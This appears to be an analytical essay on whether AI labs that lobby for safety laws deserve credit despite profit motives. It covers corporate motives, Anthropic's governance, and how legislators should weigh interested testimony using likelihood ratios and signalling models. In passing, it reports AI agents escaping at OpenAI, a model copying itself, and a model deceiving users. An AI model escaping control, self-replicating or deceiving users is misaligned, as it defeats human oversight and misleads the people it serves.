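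Isserow calls Stratton-Lake's version a *filter*, because every action has to pass a moral check first. One objection is that friends sometimes want help given out of affection, without such a check. John may be a little disappointed if Beth helps him only after judging that it is permissible. Isserow doesn't think this takes away the moral worth of her help. The objection is even weaker for labs, because legislators don't want a lab to lobby without its owner first considering whether it is right to do so.

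Isserow's better objection is that the filter excludes too many people. Devoted parents make great sacrifices for their children without checking whether each one is permissible. Some would go ahead even if it meant breaking a more important promise to someone else, but their sacrifice still seems admirable when it is in fact right. Similarly, a lab owner might be so frightened of the virus that she would lie to a legislature to get the law passed, though today she has no need to and tells the truth. Isserow's reasoning would allow her credit for today's testimony, though the legislators would still be wise to check what she tells them next year.

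Paul Benson's 1987 version is more like a sleeping bodyguard. The person acts freely on her other motives, and her conscience intervenes only when something suggests she is about to do wrong. His description covers nonmoral motives in general, so it may allow moral worth to an action prompted by profit. Isserow objects that a sleeping bodyguard hasn't done anything. She imagines a student, Don, who lets Beth do all of their joint project, then assures her he would have stepped in if she had fallen ill. Don deserves no credit for the good grade. The objection is strongest against someone like Sorrel's owner. Beth at least wanted to help John, but if Sorrel's owner wanted only the money and nothing prompted her conscience to intervene, she had no good motive for what she did.

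Benson also requires the commitment to morality to be strong enough to overcome temptation in other situations. Isserow thinks this asks too much. In another of her examples, Don is a very selfish man who hears a child crying in a collapsing building, hesitates, then runs in to save her. He deserves praise for this, however badly he behaves for the rest of the year. Similarly, Rowan's owner could deserve credit for spending $10 million to save lives even if she would abandon all her principles for a billion. This defence doesn't help Sorrel's owner. Isserow compares people who do right for purely selfish reasons to a politician who visits children's hospitals whenever he falls behind in the polls.

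A filter may still be the better policy for a lab, even if moral worth doesn't require one. Staff use a filter if they test every model before release, and a bodyguard if they investigate only after a warning sign. Baron wants a moral check because attachment to a friend can create "moral blind spots". Attachment to $15 million can do the same, and it gives people a motive not to notice the warning sign.

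### Adding motives or averaging them

Isserow is drawn to a pluralist view, on which moral worth can come either from wanting to do right or from caring about the things that make an action right. She suggests that W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), was also a pluralist about morally good motives. But even if we know which motives are good, we still need a way to value an action done from both a good motive and a neutral one.

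One way to assign partial credit is to add up the value of the motives. Suppose the concern Rowan's owner has for the people in danger is worth 8 points and her interest in market share is worth 0, for a total of 8. Another way is to take an average, weighted by how much each motive influenced her. Preventing deaths had three quarters of the influence, so she gets 6. Now suppose the law would bring her $12 million in new business instead of $6 million. Preventing deaths then has 60% of the influence, and her average falls to 4.8, though she cares about those people as much as before.

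Adding up the moral worth of a person's motives seems fairer than averaging it. Averaging is a milder form of the exclusion thesis, because it takes credit away from people who happen to profit from a good deed. Adding also fits better with Arpaly's view, which judges people by how much they care and not by what else they want.

A bad motive could still lower the total. When Arpaly discusses blame, she distinguishes neutral motives, such as love of money, from sinister ones, such as wanting someone to suffer. Wanting a rival's customers is neutral. If Rowan's owner also looked forward to seeing the rival's founder ruined, she would deserve less than 8.

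## Can a company have motives?

The owners of Rowan and Hazel could each explain why they asked for the testing law. Anthropic and OpenAI have thousands of employees, and critics usually accuse the company rather than particular employees, as Sacks did when he wrote that Anthropic was running a capture strategy. Philosophers developed theories of moral worth for individual people, and Dubbink and van Liedekerke deliberately set aside corporate action. If only people have motives, "Anthropic wants regulation for the money" is shorthand for a claim about certain people at Anthropic, and the critic should be able to name them.

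### French's decision structure

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have reasons of its own. He thought every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of who holds which post and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules, usually in company policy, for recognising when a decision counts as the company's.

French's example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. Suppose one executive votes to join because he wants a promotion, and another because she is afraid of the chairman. Their private reasons explain their votes. But if they followed the company's procedure, and the decision carried out its established policy, French would say that Gulf joined for a corporate reason. On this view, an Anthropic employee who praises a bill on her own social media account speaks only for herself. If someone authorized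 to speak for Anthropic endorses the bill in line with company policy, Anthropic has endorsed it, and the policy supplies the reason.

Critics objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their organization charts describe. A lab might have a written policy of putting safety first and a finance chief who quietly blocks anything expensive. French could answer that the rule the finance chief enforces is the real policy. That seems right, but then nobody can discover a company's reasons just by reading its documents. Thomas Donaldson objected that a cat hunting a mouse also acts with a purpose, and nobody thinks the cat is a moral agent. *A Kantian Approach to Corporate Moral Agency* (Schäckermann, 2006) discusses this criticism along with several others.

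### A law that no director supports

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the idea firmer support in *Group Agency* (2011). They describe a group agent as a group organised so that it has goals, forms views about its situation, and acts on both. They argue that such a group can't always take its views from a majority of its members.

Juniper, another invented lab, has three directors. Its rules require it to support a safety law if the danger is serious, the law would reduce the danger, and Juniper can afford to comply.

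| | Serious danger? | Would the law reduce it? | Affordable? | Support the law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three directors think Juniper should not support the law, each for a different reason. Yet on each question, two of the three answer yes. If the board goes by the majority answer to each question, Juniper supports a law that none of its directors would support. If the board votes directly on the law, it rejects it unanimously, even though a majority accepts each condition for supporting it.

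List and Pettit think a group must avoid such contradictions if other people are to deal with it as an agent, so it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject. They conclude that a group can have a mind of its own in a modest sense. Its views depend entirely on what its members do, but they are not simply the members' views added together.

But the example is about judgements, and a motive is more than a judgement. Juniper's motive depends on which questions its rules make the board ask. Suppose the rules made the board ask instead whether the law would hurt Juniper's rivals. Juniper would then have a commercial motive, even if the same three people sat on the board and had the same private feelings about the public.

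### The view that only people have motives

Many philosophers think that saying a company has motives is only a way of talking. A thesis by Jacobsen contrasts Pettit with Manuel Velasquez, who regards talk of an incorporated group as a metaphorical way of saying "a group of people". On this view, Juniper doesn't want anything, and all that happened is that three people accepted a voting rule and followed it. Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues more narrowly that even if some groups are moral agents, business corporations are not, so the state should not prosecute them for crimes.

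The University of Vienna's *Project Description* explains that individualists can still praise or blame a company, but they think this always involves praising or blaming a member, such as the chief executive. It can be hard to choose which member. Pettit, in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, observes that what a club does, its membership does. But a company has directors who govern it, shareholders who invest in it, and managers and workers it employs, and none of these groups is the company.

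Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, accepts that groups can have intentions but argues that the main evidence for them should be the intentions of the members involved in the group's internal processes. This is sensible advice for judging a lab, whichever side is right about the metaphysics. But Juniper's case shows that an investigator also needs to know the rules, because interviews with the three directors alone would suggest that their company was about to oppose the law.

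Sometimes even a full investigation might find no corporate motive. Michael Bratman points out that people in an organisation can agree on what to do but disagree so much about why they should do it that the organisation has no reason of its own. If one director supports a law to save lives, another to please customers, and a third to end the meeting sooner, then "They only did it for the money" and "They did it for the public" are both false of the company.

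### Can a company deserve praise?

Philosophers have written more about blaming companies than about praising them. Rozeboom's *Corporate Moral Credit* (2024) is an exception, and it begins with the software company Salesforce. After protests against police violence, Salesforce promised to double the number of Black employees in leadership and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses. Assuming it was right to make these promises, did Salesforce deserve credit, or was it only protecting itself from bad publicity?

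Rozeboom thinks credit requires goodwill towards the people an action affects. In one of his examples, Charity enjoys helping people the way others enjoy baking bread. Carey deserves more credit, because she helps out of care for the person in front of her. Rozeboom argues that companies can meet this requirement even though they have no feelings, because feelings matter here mainly as a sign of how someone makes decisions. A person who cares about others understands what her actions will be like for them, notices what might harm them, and wants to remove it. A company can do the equivalent through its decision procedures.

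For example, a lab could require a report on who might be hurt before every release, and let its safety chief stop the release. Before lobbying, it could require staff to find out whom a proposed law would protect and whom it would put out of business. Rozeboom does not require such a company to be indifferent to profit or competitive advantage, so a lab with mixed motives could qualify. He takes no position on how many real companies do.

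However, a lab might adopt all these procedures because large customers insist on them. Rozeboom would have to answer that the lab's concern must be direct, so that the people at risk count in its decisions even when no customer is asking. An outsider can read the procedures but can't easily see how much they affect decisions in a meeting. Rozeboom's later paper, *Corporate Sincerity* (2025), treats this as a question about whether the company is sincere, which can stay open after everyone agrees that it did the right thing.

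Some philosophers go further and argue that a company can deserve praise when none of its members does. Jessica Brown imagines a charity that does the right thing for the right reasons, although its members take part for the wrong ones. One member wants to impress his girlfriend, which can't be the charity's reason. An individualist would reply that any praise the members don't deserve belongs to the people who set the charity up.

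### Sincere people in a company that isn't

When a lab asks for a law, at least three kinds of people are usually involved: the chief executive who writes essays supporting it, the policy staff who draft amendments and meet legislators, and the directors and investors who permit the effort. The chief executive may fear a catastrophe, while a lobbyist may want a promotion and an investor may expect the share price to rise. An essay by Dario Amodei is therefore much stronger evidence of his own motives than of why Anthropic's directors let the policy team spend money on the same cause.

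Suppose the policy staff at Linden, an invented lab, recommend supporting ten safety laws over several years, and believe in all ten. The directors approve the four they expect to raise profits and reject the rest as "not a priority this year". The chief executive, who also believes in the laws, writes four essays supporting the approved ones. Everyone who speaks for Linden in public is sincere, yet Linden supports a law only when its directors expect it to raise profits. If Henson's test applies to companies, Linden fails it, because concern for safety would not have been enough on its own to win the company's support.

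Hiring can have the same effect. A lab that expects to gain from regulation has a commercial reason to hire people who believe in it, because they argue for it convincingly.

Maple is the reverse. Its retired founders left a rule that the company must support any safety law recommended by an outside panel of scientists, and they tied everyone's pay to following it. The present directors and staff care only about their pay. They campaign for a law that will cost Maple $50 million because they would lose their jobs if they broke the rule. Maple's support doesn't depend on its profit, so French could say that Maple acted for the sake of safety. Velasquez would credit the retired founders.

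### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking for tools to pace AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

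In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz relays a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google that evening. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of each company's staff, based on rough staff totals from LinkedIn.

The letter is good evidence that many people inside the labs are worried. The anonymous signatures are especially hard to explain as self-promotion, since they bring the signatories no public credit. The letter is weaker evidence about the companies. About nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed, although some may not have seen it yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories also wanted different things. At OpenAI, Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, while Leo Gao described "a deadly race" that nobody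 would leave unilaterally. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks its wording about risks is deliberately ambiguous to attract more signatures. Over a thousand people agreed on a request but not on the reasons for it, which resembles Bratman's case.

OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter in their own names. On French's account, the companies themselves performed these acts. The endorsements required little sacrifice, because the signatories asked for preparation and not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories also wrote that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They evidently did not expect their worries alone to change what their employers did.

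A company may also have a commercial motive if it supports regulation partly to keep employees who worry about AI's risks to the public. Their concern would then be one reason supporting regulation is profitable.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a structure that is supposed to protect its mission from investors. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh shareholders' interests alongside those of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors of an ordinary corporation have less freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), a law professor says Elon Musk's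 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have violated their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner.

The more unusual part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees. It owns a single share that pays nothing but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. Another single share, held through a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so public shareholders have practically no say.

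The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors directly, and the other shareholders, a group the founders control, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Mowshowitz, reading the prospectus, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

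None of this shows that Anthropic acts for the public. The law lets its directors consider the public benefit, but they could do so every time and still choose profit. However, the company's structure prevents outside shareholders from voting to make it lobby for whatever is most profitable, so if its support for regulation turns out to depend on profit, the founders will have chosen or accepted that. Because the founders control the company, its motives also depend unusually heavily on theirs.

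The founders also have a large financial interest. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns roughly 1.4%, worth about $21 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL mentions. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish motive for profit but could strengthen an unselfish one, because a founder with a favourite cause will have more to give if the shares go up.

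Formal control can also fail. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was reinstated within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its employees and its supply of computing power.

### Does competition choose the motive?

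Some critics think it doesn't matter what the founders want or how they arrange the voting. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, which only investors and large technology companies can provide, and they expect a return. If a lab gives up revenue for safety, it attracts less money, trains weaker models and loses customers to labs that made no such sacrifice. After a few years, the only labs left at the frontier are those that put profit first, even if their founders never meant to.

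Anthropic's prospectus offers some support for this. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The cash and the share sale together would cover only about a quarter of the commitments, so Anthropic needs a great deal of future revenue.

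The economist Armen Alchian gave a careful version of the selection argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that markets keep the companies that make a profit, whether they planned it or were lucky. On his account, a company must make some profit to survive, but it doesn't have to make the greatest possible profit or be motivated by profit at all. This leaves some room for sacrifice. If two labs start at the same size, and one grows by 50% a year while the other spends more on safety and grows by 45%, the second will be about 16% smaller after five years. It will still exist unless customers abandon any lab that falls slightly behind. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents' escape in July, according to Altman's account in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and it remained one of the leading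 labs.

A better reply, specific to regulation, is that a common rule removes a careful lab's disadvantage, so leaders who cared about safety but could not sustain that disadvantage alone would ask for one. The selection argument therefore gives a sincere lab a good reason to lobby, so it can't by itself show that the lobbying is insincere.

This reply works less well for a law that would make the whole industry less profitable, because investors could move their money to another industry or country. It also doesn't account for investors choosing which founders to support. They may prefer a founder who sincerely believes safety is good for business, since she will rarely propose anything that costs them money. If she is wrong about whether some law is good for business, and the directors refuse to support it, her company will behave like Linden.

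## Does self-interest make a lab's warnings weaker evidence?

Linden's chief executive believes everything she wrote in her four essays, but the legislators who read them know that her company expects to make money from the laws she supports. They may not care whether she deserves moral credit, but they want to know whether the danger is real and how much weight to give her warnings.

### Arguments and testimony

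Suppose she writes that Linden's newest model guided nine out of twenty untrained volunteers through a step in making a dangerous virus, and she publishes the test so that a university can repeat it. This is an argument, and other people can check its premises. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the argument is as good from her as from a professor who owns no shares. Suppose instead she writes that she has seen results she can't publish, and that they frighten her. This is *testimony*, a claim that people have only her word for, so her interest in the law now matters.

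Rejecting an argument because of who made it is called arguing *ad hominem*, or "against the person". Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, explains that logic textbooks call the attack *circumstantial* when the critic attributes someone's position to self-interest or dogmatic bias. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* gives the example of a critic who rejects an argument for a bigger military budget because the person making it works in a munitions factory. The country might need the bigger budget regardless of where that person works.

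*Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that someone who doubts a person's testimony is responding to a statement, not to an argument. So a legislator who doubts the executive's unpublished results makes no mistake in logic.

Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, suggests asking, among other things, whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility, and whether the critic of an ad hominem attack concludes only that her credibility is open to question or that what she says is false. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity, but he commits a fallacy if he dismisses the argument as worthless, because the parent might have good evidence about smoking and lung disease. Walton wrote these questions for people who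 contradict themselves, but they work just as well for people who stand to gain from what they say.

In the Washington Examiner piece on Amodei, the regulatory adviser Eric Miller says people should be a little sceptical of the motivations of someone so "economically vested" in AI. This is a fair reason to give Amodei's testimony less weight. Miller also argues that American export controls on chips, which Amodei supports, backfired because China reacted by spending billions on its own chip industry. Anyone can look into that argument, and its strength doesn't depend on Miller's own financial interests.

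Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, complain that Sam Altman spoke to the Senate in "handwaving vagaries" and should have stated any specific concerns plainly. This is a sensible request, because specific concerns are easier to check. Altman did name at least one at the hearing, the risk that a model might copy itself. But Crombie and Nicastro also write that he was "practically courting policymakers for protection", and their main evidence is that OpenAI would profit from that protection.

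Most of what labs publish is partly argument and partly testimony. Few legislators can repeat a virology test, and outsiders can't run one on an unreleased model without the lab's permission, so they must partly take the lab's word even for published results. A lab can also mislead people without publishing anything false, for example by reporting one test in which the model was useful and leaving out nineteen in which it was useless.

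Economists have studied this kind of selective honesty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of communication into those in which people can hide information but not lie, and those in which they can lie freely. If speakers can only hide information, a listener who knows what they want can assume that whatever they hide doesn't help their case. If a lab that wants strict rules says it ran twenty tests but publishes only one, legislators can reasonably guess that the other nineteen found little cause for alarm.

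Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A senator who has just heard how much Amodei's shares are worth may find Amodei's next argument less convincing, without being able to say what is wrong with it.

### The director of a coal company

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss an example in which Wilma argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. They call this a *bias* attack, and use "circumstantial" only for accusations of inconsistency. They think Bob's remark is useful, especially if Wilma had not disclosed her job, but that people easily make the mistake of assuming it settles the argument.

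They also notice that Wilma will be criticized whatever she says about acid rain. Her critics will call her biased if she says it is a minor problem, and if she says it is serious, they will ask why she works for a company that causes it. By this reasoning, coal directors should never discuss acid rain, although some of them know a lot about it.

The labs are in an even worse position than Wilma, whom nobody suspects of profiting from fear of acid rain. Critics can compare a lab to a tobacco company if it says that AI is safe. If it says that AI is dangerous, they can ask why it builds AI and accuse it of bias, because the warning might bring rules that hurt its competitors.

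Krabbe and Walton argue that an accusation of bias calls for a response, and that the accused person must have a real chance to give one. Wilma, the coal director, could admit that people would expect someone in her job to hold her view, then point to an independent agency's investigation that reached the same conclusion. A critic who says that no coal director can ever be objective, whatever she cites, has *poisoned the well*. Someone who replies to every lab study with "they would say that" does the same.

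The paper's title comes from another kind of attack. A retired Dutch general says that his country should send ground troops to the Gulf, and his grandson replies that it's all very well for him, since he won't have to go. The grandson is objecting that the burden would fall on other people, not that the general is biased. A startup could make the same objection to a rich lab that asks for expensive tests. The objection is a weak reason to ignore the lab, because the tests would be no more useful if a poor company had asked for them, but it is a good reason to find out who would pay.

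### What a warning is worth

If a lab's testimony deserves less weight, probability can show how much less. The *likelihood ratio* of a warning is how many times as probable the warning is if the risk is serious as it is if the risk isn't. The numbers below are invented.

A legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that some risk is serious. A scientist with no stake in it would warn about the risk with probability 0.8 if it were serious, and would mistakenly warn with probability 0.1 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio of her warning is 0.8 divided by 0.1, or 8.

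Suppose 20 of 100 risks like this one are serious, and the scientist warns about 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Of her 24 warnings, 16 are correct, so after hearing one the legislator should put the chance that the risk is serious at about 67%. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same result, since a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and 8 times that is 8 to 4.

Suppose that 20 of 100 possible risks are serious, and that a lab that expects to gain from warnings warns about 16 of those 20 and 40 of the other 80. Only 16 of its 56 warnings would be correct.

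| Who warns | Probability of warning if serious | Probability of warning if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance the risk is serious, after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Lab that gains from warnings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29% |
| Lab that would warn regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% |

Even a lab that would warn whether or not the risk was real leaves the legislator's estimate at 20%, where it started. Self-interest can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that the risk is imaginary. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI is probably safe because a lab profits from fear of it.

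A lab's warning would be evidence against a serious risk only if the lab were more likely to give it when the risk wasn't serious. This could happen if labs with dangerous products kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, while labs with harmless ones felt free to sound frightening. If the probability of a warning were 0.3 when the risk was serious and 0.6 when it wasn't, a warning would lower a 20% chance of serious risk to 11%. But a critic would need evidence that labs behave this way, and a profit motive alone doesn't show it.

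The lab in the second row isn't necessarily lying, since people tend to find evidence more convincing when they would benefit from its conclusion. Someone who joined Anthropic because she was already afraid of AI might also warn about it whatever the tests showed, even if she never thought about her shares. If the legislator learned that a lab's executives were sincere, she would know they weren't lying, but she still wouldn't know how often they were wrong. The greedy directors of Tarn, who checked their figures because they were afraid of exposure, might be better witnesses than sincere people who never check.

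### How precise can an interested lab be?

Labs also say how bad a danger is, and they may exaggerate. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who knows more but wants something different. In their model, the speaker can make any claim without penalty and the listener can't check it, which economists call *cheap talk*.

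Suppose the danger from a new model is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely, and only the lab knows the number. The legislature wants the strictness of its rules to equal the danger, so a danger of 50 calls for a strictness of 50. The lab would profit from strict rules and wants them 10 points stricter than the legislature does. Each is worse off the further the rules are from what it wants.

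If the legislature believed whatever number the lab reported, a lab that saw a danger of 50 would report 60. Knowing this, the legislature would subtract 10, but the lab would then report 70, so the legislature couldn't believe any exact figure.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the lab says only "low", meaning 0 to 30, or "high", meaning 30 to 100, and the legislature sets strictness at the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. A lab that sees a danger of 20 wants a strictness of 30. Saying "low" makes the rules 15 points too weak for it, while saying "high" makes them 35 points too strict, so it truthfully says "low". The boundary has to be at 30 because a lab that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a strictness of 40, which is 25 points from either result, and so has no preference.

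If what the lab and the legislature want differs by 10 points, the lab can credibly use at most two ranges. With a 2-point difference, it could use up to five: 0 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 36, 36 to 64, and 64 to 100. With a difference of 25 points or more, the legislature would learn nothing from the lab. Lecture slides from Columbia University derive such ranges step by step.

Sobel and Crawford show that this pattern is general. A biased speaker reports only a range. If the two sides settle on the most detailed set of ranges available, the listener does better the closer their interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs, but the theorem is correct. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people can tell each other everything when their interests are the same, but nothing useful when their interests are directly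 opposed.

The interests of a lab and a legislature partly align, since neither wants a catastrophe. If the theory is right, legislators should take seriously a lab's rough estimate of the size of a danger but disregard any more precise figure.

The ranges in the example are also uneven. If a lab wants strict rules, its "high" could mean 35 or 95, while its "low" means 30 at most, so the legislature learns less from the lab's warning than from its reassurance. If a lab wants rules 10 points too weak, the boundary is at 70, so its warning places the danger between 70 and 100, and its reassurance is less precise than its warning.

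This hurts the lab too. Before it knows how large the danger is, the lab would do better on average if the legislature could believe more detailed reports. It therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check what it says, which may be part of the appeal of giving evaluators permanent access, as Amodei proposed in September.

SB 53 bans labs from making materially false statements, and investors can sue them over a misleading prospectus. But these penalties discourage false figures more than vague alarm, because it is very hard to prove that "AI could be catastrophic" is false.

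### A criminal who wants stricter courts

In experiments published in 1966, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested how persuasive people are when they argue against their own interest. Students read a statement supposedly from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who wanted the courts to be either stricter or more lenient. The criminal hardly changed anyone's mind when he asked for leniency, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly reports, and did about as well as the prosecutor.

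Likelihood ratios show why this is a reasonable way to listen. A criminal would probably ask for lenient courts whether or not the courts were too harsh, so his request is weak evidence that they are. He would be much less likely to ask for stricter courts unless he believed they were necessary. But the experiments measured what persuaded the students, not whether they were right to be persuaded, and a real prisoner might praise strict courts to impress a parole board.

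A lab's interests are less obvious than the criminal's, which the students could easily see. Its warnings may bring rules that favour it, but they may also frighten customers, help the other side in a lawsuit, or persuade legislators to delay its next release. Suppose a particular warning would hurt the lab more than it helped. The lab would then rarely give it if the risk weren't serious, perhaps with probability 0.05. It would also hesitate if the risk were serious, and might give the warning with probability only 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 8, the same as the scientist's, though the lab warns of a serious risk only half as often as she does.

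So people should judge a lab's warnings one at a time. A lab loses almost nothing today by saying that AI models could be very dangerous in five years, and the warning may make it look important. But it could lose customers this week if it says that the model it is selling now sometimes deceives its users. The second warning deserves more weight, unless the lab published it only because a journalist was about to report the problem.

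Anthropic cautioned investors about political backlash, which suggests that some of its warnings cost it money. This is only weak evidence, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Investors who say the danger is exaggerated

The same arithmetic applies to people who oppose regulation. Suppose an expert with no stake would call a risk exaggerated with probability 0.9 if it weren't serious and 0.2 if it were. Her reassurance would lower the legislator's estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 20% to about 5%. An investor in AI startups might say the same thing with probability 0.9 if the risk weren't serious and 0.75 if it were, since strict rules could cost him money either way. His reassurance would lower the estimate only to about 17%.

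If a lab has already raised a legislator's estimate to 29% and the investor then disagrees, her estimate falls to 25%, so she has learned very little from the two of them, though both were confident. If the investor had instead said that the danger was real and that he would accept a rule that cost him money, she should probably have given his statement more weight than the lab's.

The investor Gavin Baker's story about Amodei's expectations for Anthropic is second-hand, and the public can't check either the story or Anthropic's denial. Crombie, who criticised Altman in Econlib, co-founded a startup. That is a reason to be careful about his view of Altman's motives, but not about his argument that a licensing agency would keep new companies out of the market. Whether that argument is right depends on the details of the licence.

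Opponents of regulation also choose their evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of public comments on American tobacco rules. Opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had a conflict of interest or had not been peer-reviewed. An official could still have checked those sources' claims, but would have had good reason to check them first.

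### People with nothing to gain

After the lab's warning, the legislator thinks there is a 29% chance that the danger is real. If the scientist with no stake then runs her own tests and also warns of it, that estimate rises to 76%. Her warning alone would have raised it to 67%, so the lab's warning adds 9 percentage points when combined with her stronger evidence.

This works only if she reaches her conclusion independently. If she has read only the lab's summary and repeats it, the figure should stay at 29%. Most real cases lie between these two. Tran and colleagues mention the concern that AI companies control much of the data and computing power that researchers need, and also fund academic research. A university scientist with no shares in a lab still has something to lose if she depends on it for access to its models.

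The labs' agreement with one another is weaker support than it looks. If three labs each had a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and decided separately whether to warn, their warnings together would raise a 20% probability to 51%. If all three want the same rule for the same commercial reason, the second and third warnings add little to the first. Agreement between people whose interests conflict is much stronger evidence. When a large lab, an investor in startups and a retired scientist all say that a danger is real, no single interest explains their agreement.

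People with no stake are also hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI models, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. Leaving removed one interest, but anyone who has spent years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, has a reputation to protect.

Checkable evidence avoids much of this difficulty, and Tran and colleagues looked at how much of it companies give US officials. US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule. The researchers analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 federal agencies, leaving out mass campaigns and attachments under two pages. They used language models to find the sources each comment cited, then compared kinds of commenter, holding comment length constant.

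Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Only private individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. If companies were burying officials in technical material, a tactic known as *information capture*, people would expect roughly the opposite. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone make this tactic possible. They think businesses argue less and rely more on their status and experience.

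The researchers add that the small number of citations conflicts with the industry's own calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they suspect may be a way to delay regulation. The citation count isn't enough to confirm that suspicion, because they didn't examine how commenters used their sources or whether officials were influenced by them, and their "businesses" category includes many companies that aren't AI labs. A company describing what a rule would cost it may also have no one else to cite. A long list of sources doesn't show that a commenter is disinterested either, since trade associations, which typically represent businesses, cited more sources than businesses did.

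The researchers found no reliable difference between how often businesses and other commenters cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do it more, as an earlier study had found for the food industry. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research articles, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

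## What does a lab's conduct reveal about its motives?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". A company that cared only about profit could have written the same thing, so people who doubt the claim look at what Anthropic does. Conduct is better evidence than an essay, but a greedy lab and a conscientious one would do many of the same things.

### Acts that separate two motives

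An observer can tell two motives apart only when they would lead to different acts. The directors of Linden, the imaginary lab, supported four of ten safety laws, the only ones they expected to raise profits. Their failure to support the other six shows that they chose which laws to support based on profit.

An act is a *costly signal* of a motive if it requires a sacrifice that someone without that motive wouldn't make. The idea is best known from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is. But if getting a degree is much harder for less able people, they may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the students learned nothing useful.

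Suppose a lab can delay a new model for two months to fix a safety problem, but the delay would cost it $100 million in sales. Suppose also that 60% of labs that care about safety would delay, and that 10% of labs that care only about profit would too, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit. The lab is then six times as likely to delay if it cares about safety, so an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that it does should raise that to about 86% after seeing it delay.

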